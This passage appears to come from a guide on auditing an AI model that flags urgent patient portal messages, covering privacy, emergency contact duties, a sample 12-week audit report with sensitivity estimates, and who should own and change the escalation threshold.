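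Privacy is a harder problem, particularly for chatbot companies, whose users may not expect anyone to read what they write. Removing names is only a partial fix. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal* (Gleason, 2026) describes a test system for patient messages. In a check, its anonymising software missed 4 of 82 identifiers. The team therefore treated every real message as private even after processing, kept it behind the institution's firewall, and limited access to approved staff. Asking for consent is more respectful but can bias the sample, as Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge, because people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't. A clinic can reduce the intrusion by using a model on its own computers to screen every message, so that people open only the flagged ones and a small random sample.

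Privacy can also conflict with the duty to help. Stamatis and colleagues could not identify the users in their data, so a psychologist who found someone in danger could not have contacted them. A clinic's auditors can contact a person in danger and must do so. They should read each message within a day or so of its arrival, while a call may still help, and have the authority to escalate it themselves. If the clinic removes names, somebody outside the audit should be able to restore them in an emergency. Similarly, US laboratories must finish reviewing the selected smears before they report the results.

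When an auditor's call prevents harm, linkage will later show no harm from the original routine label, so the clinic should record these interventions and count each one as a miss.

### What the audit report should state

For a 12-week audit with the bands above, the clinic's report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Trigger version 3, threshold 4%, unchanged throughout |
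| Definition of critical | A clinician should contact the patient the same day |
| Messages | 120,000 received; 3,600 escalated, of which 384 critical |
| Sample, 1–4% band | 2,400 of 4,800 read; 48 critical |
| Sample, below 1% | 3,600 of 111,600 read; 4 critical |
| Auditors' own catch rate | 36 of 40 planted messages |
| Estimated misses | 48 × 2 + 4 × 31 = 220, or 244 after correcting for the catch rate |
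| Estimated sensitivity | 384/(384 + 244) = 61%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46–73% |
| Read by a nurse within four hours | 345 of an estimated 628 critical messages, or 55% |
| Action on misses | Nurses phoned all 52 patients on the day of the audit |
| Owner of the threshold | The medical director |
| Condition for changing it | Escalate any band in which more than 1% of audited messages are critical |

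It should also give the results and underlying counts for each group, and how often the auditors disagreed. The interval matters as much as the estimate because four messages in the lower band account for more than half of the estimated misses.

The owner should be a named person who can both move the cutoff and hire nurses, because a cutoff that depends on capacity is partly a staffing decision. A software vendor shouldn't have that role. A vendor may also have no legal duty to collect these figures if its product falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class, so the clinic needs a contract that gives it the scores of unescalated messages and notice of every update. After a major update, the old sensitivity figure no longer applies and the sampling has to start again.

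Writing the condition in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The 1% threshold in the table follows from the clinic's own costs. In the upper band, 48 of 2,400 audited messages (2%) were critical, so the condition is met. The medical director should lower the threshold to 1% and find the staff to review about 400 more messages a week.

That would catch a little under half of the estimated misses. In the lower band, only about one message in 900 was critical, and no practical threshold would catch those. The auditors should instead look at what the four critical messages they found there had in common, and whether the decisive fact was in the patient's record or not written down anywhere.
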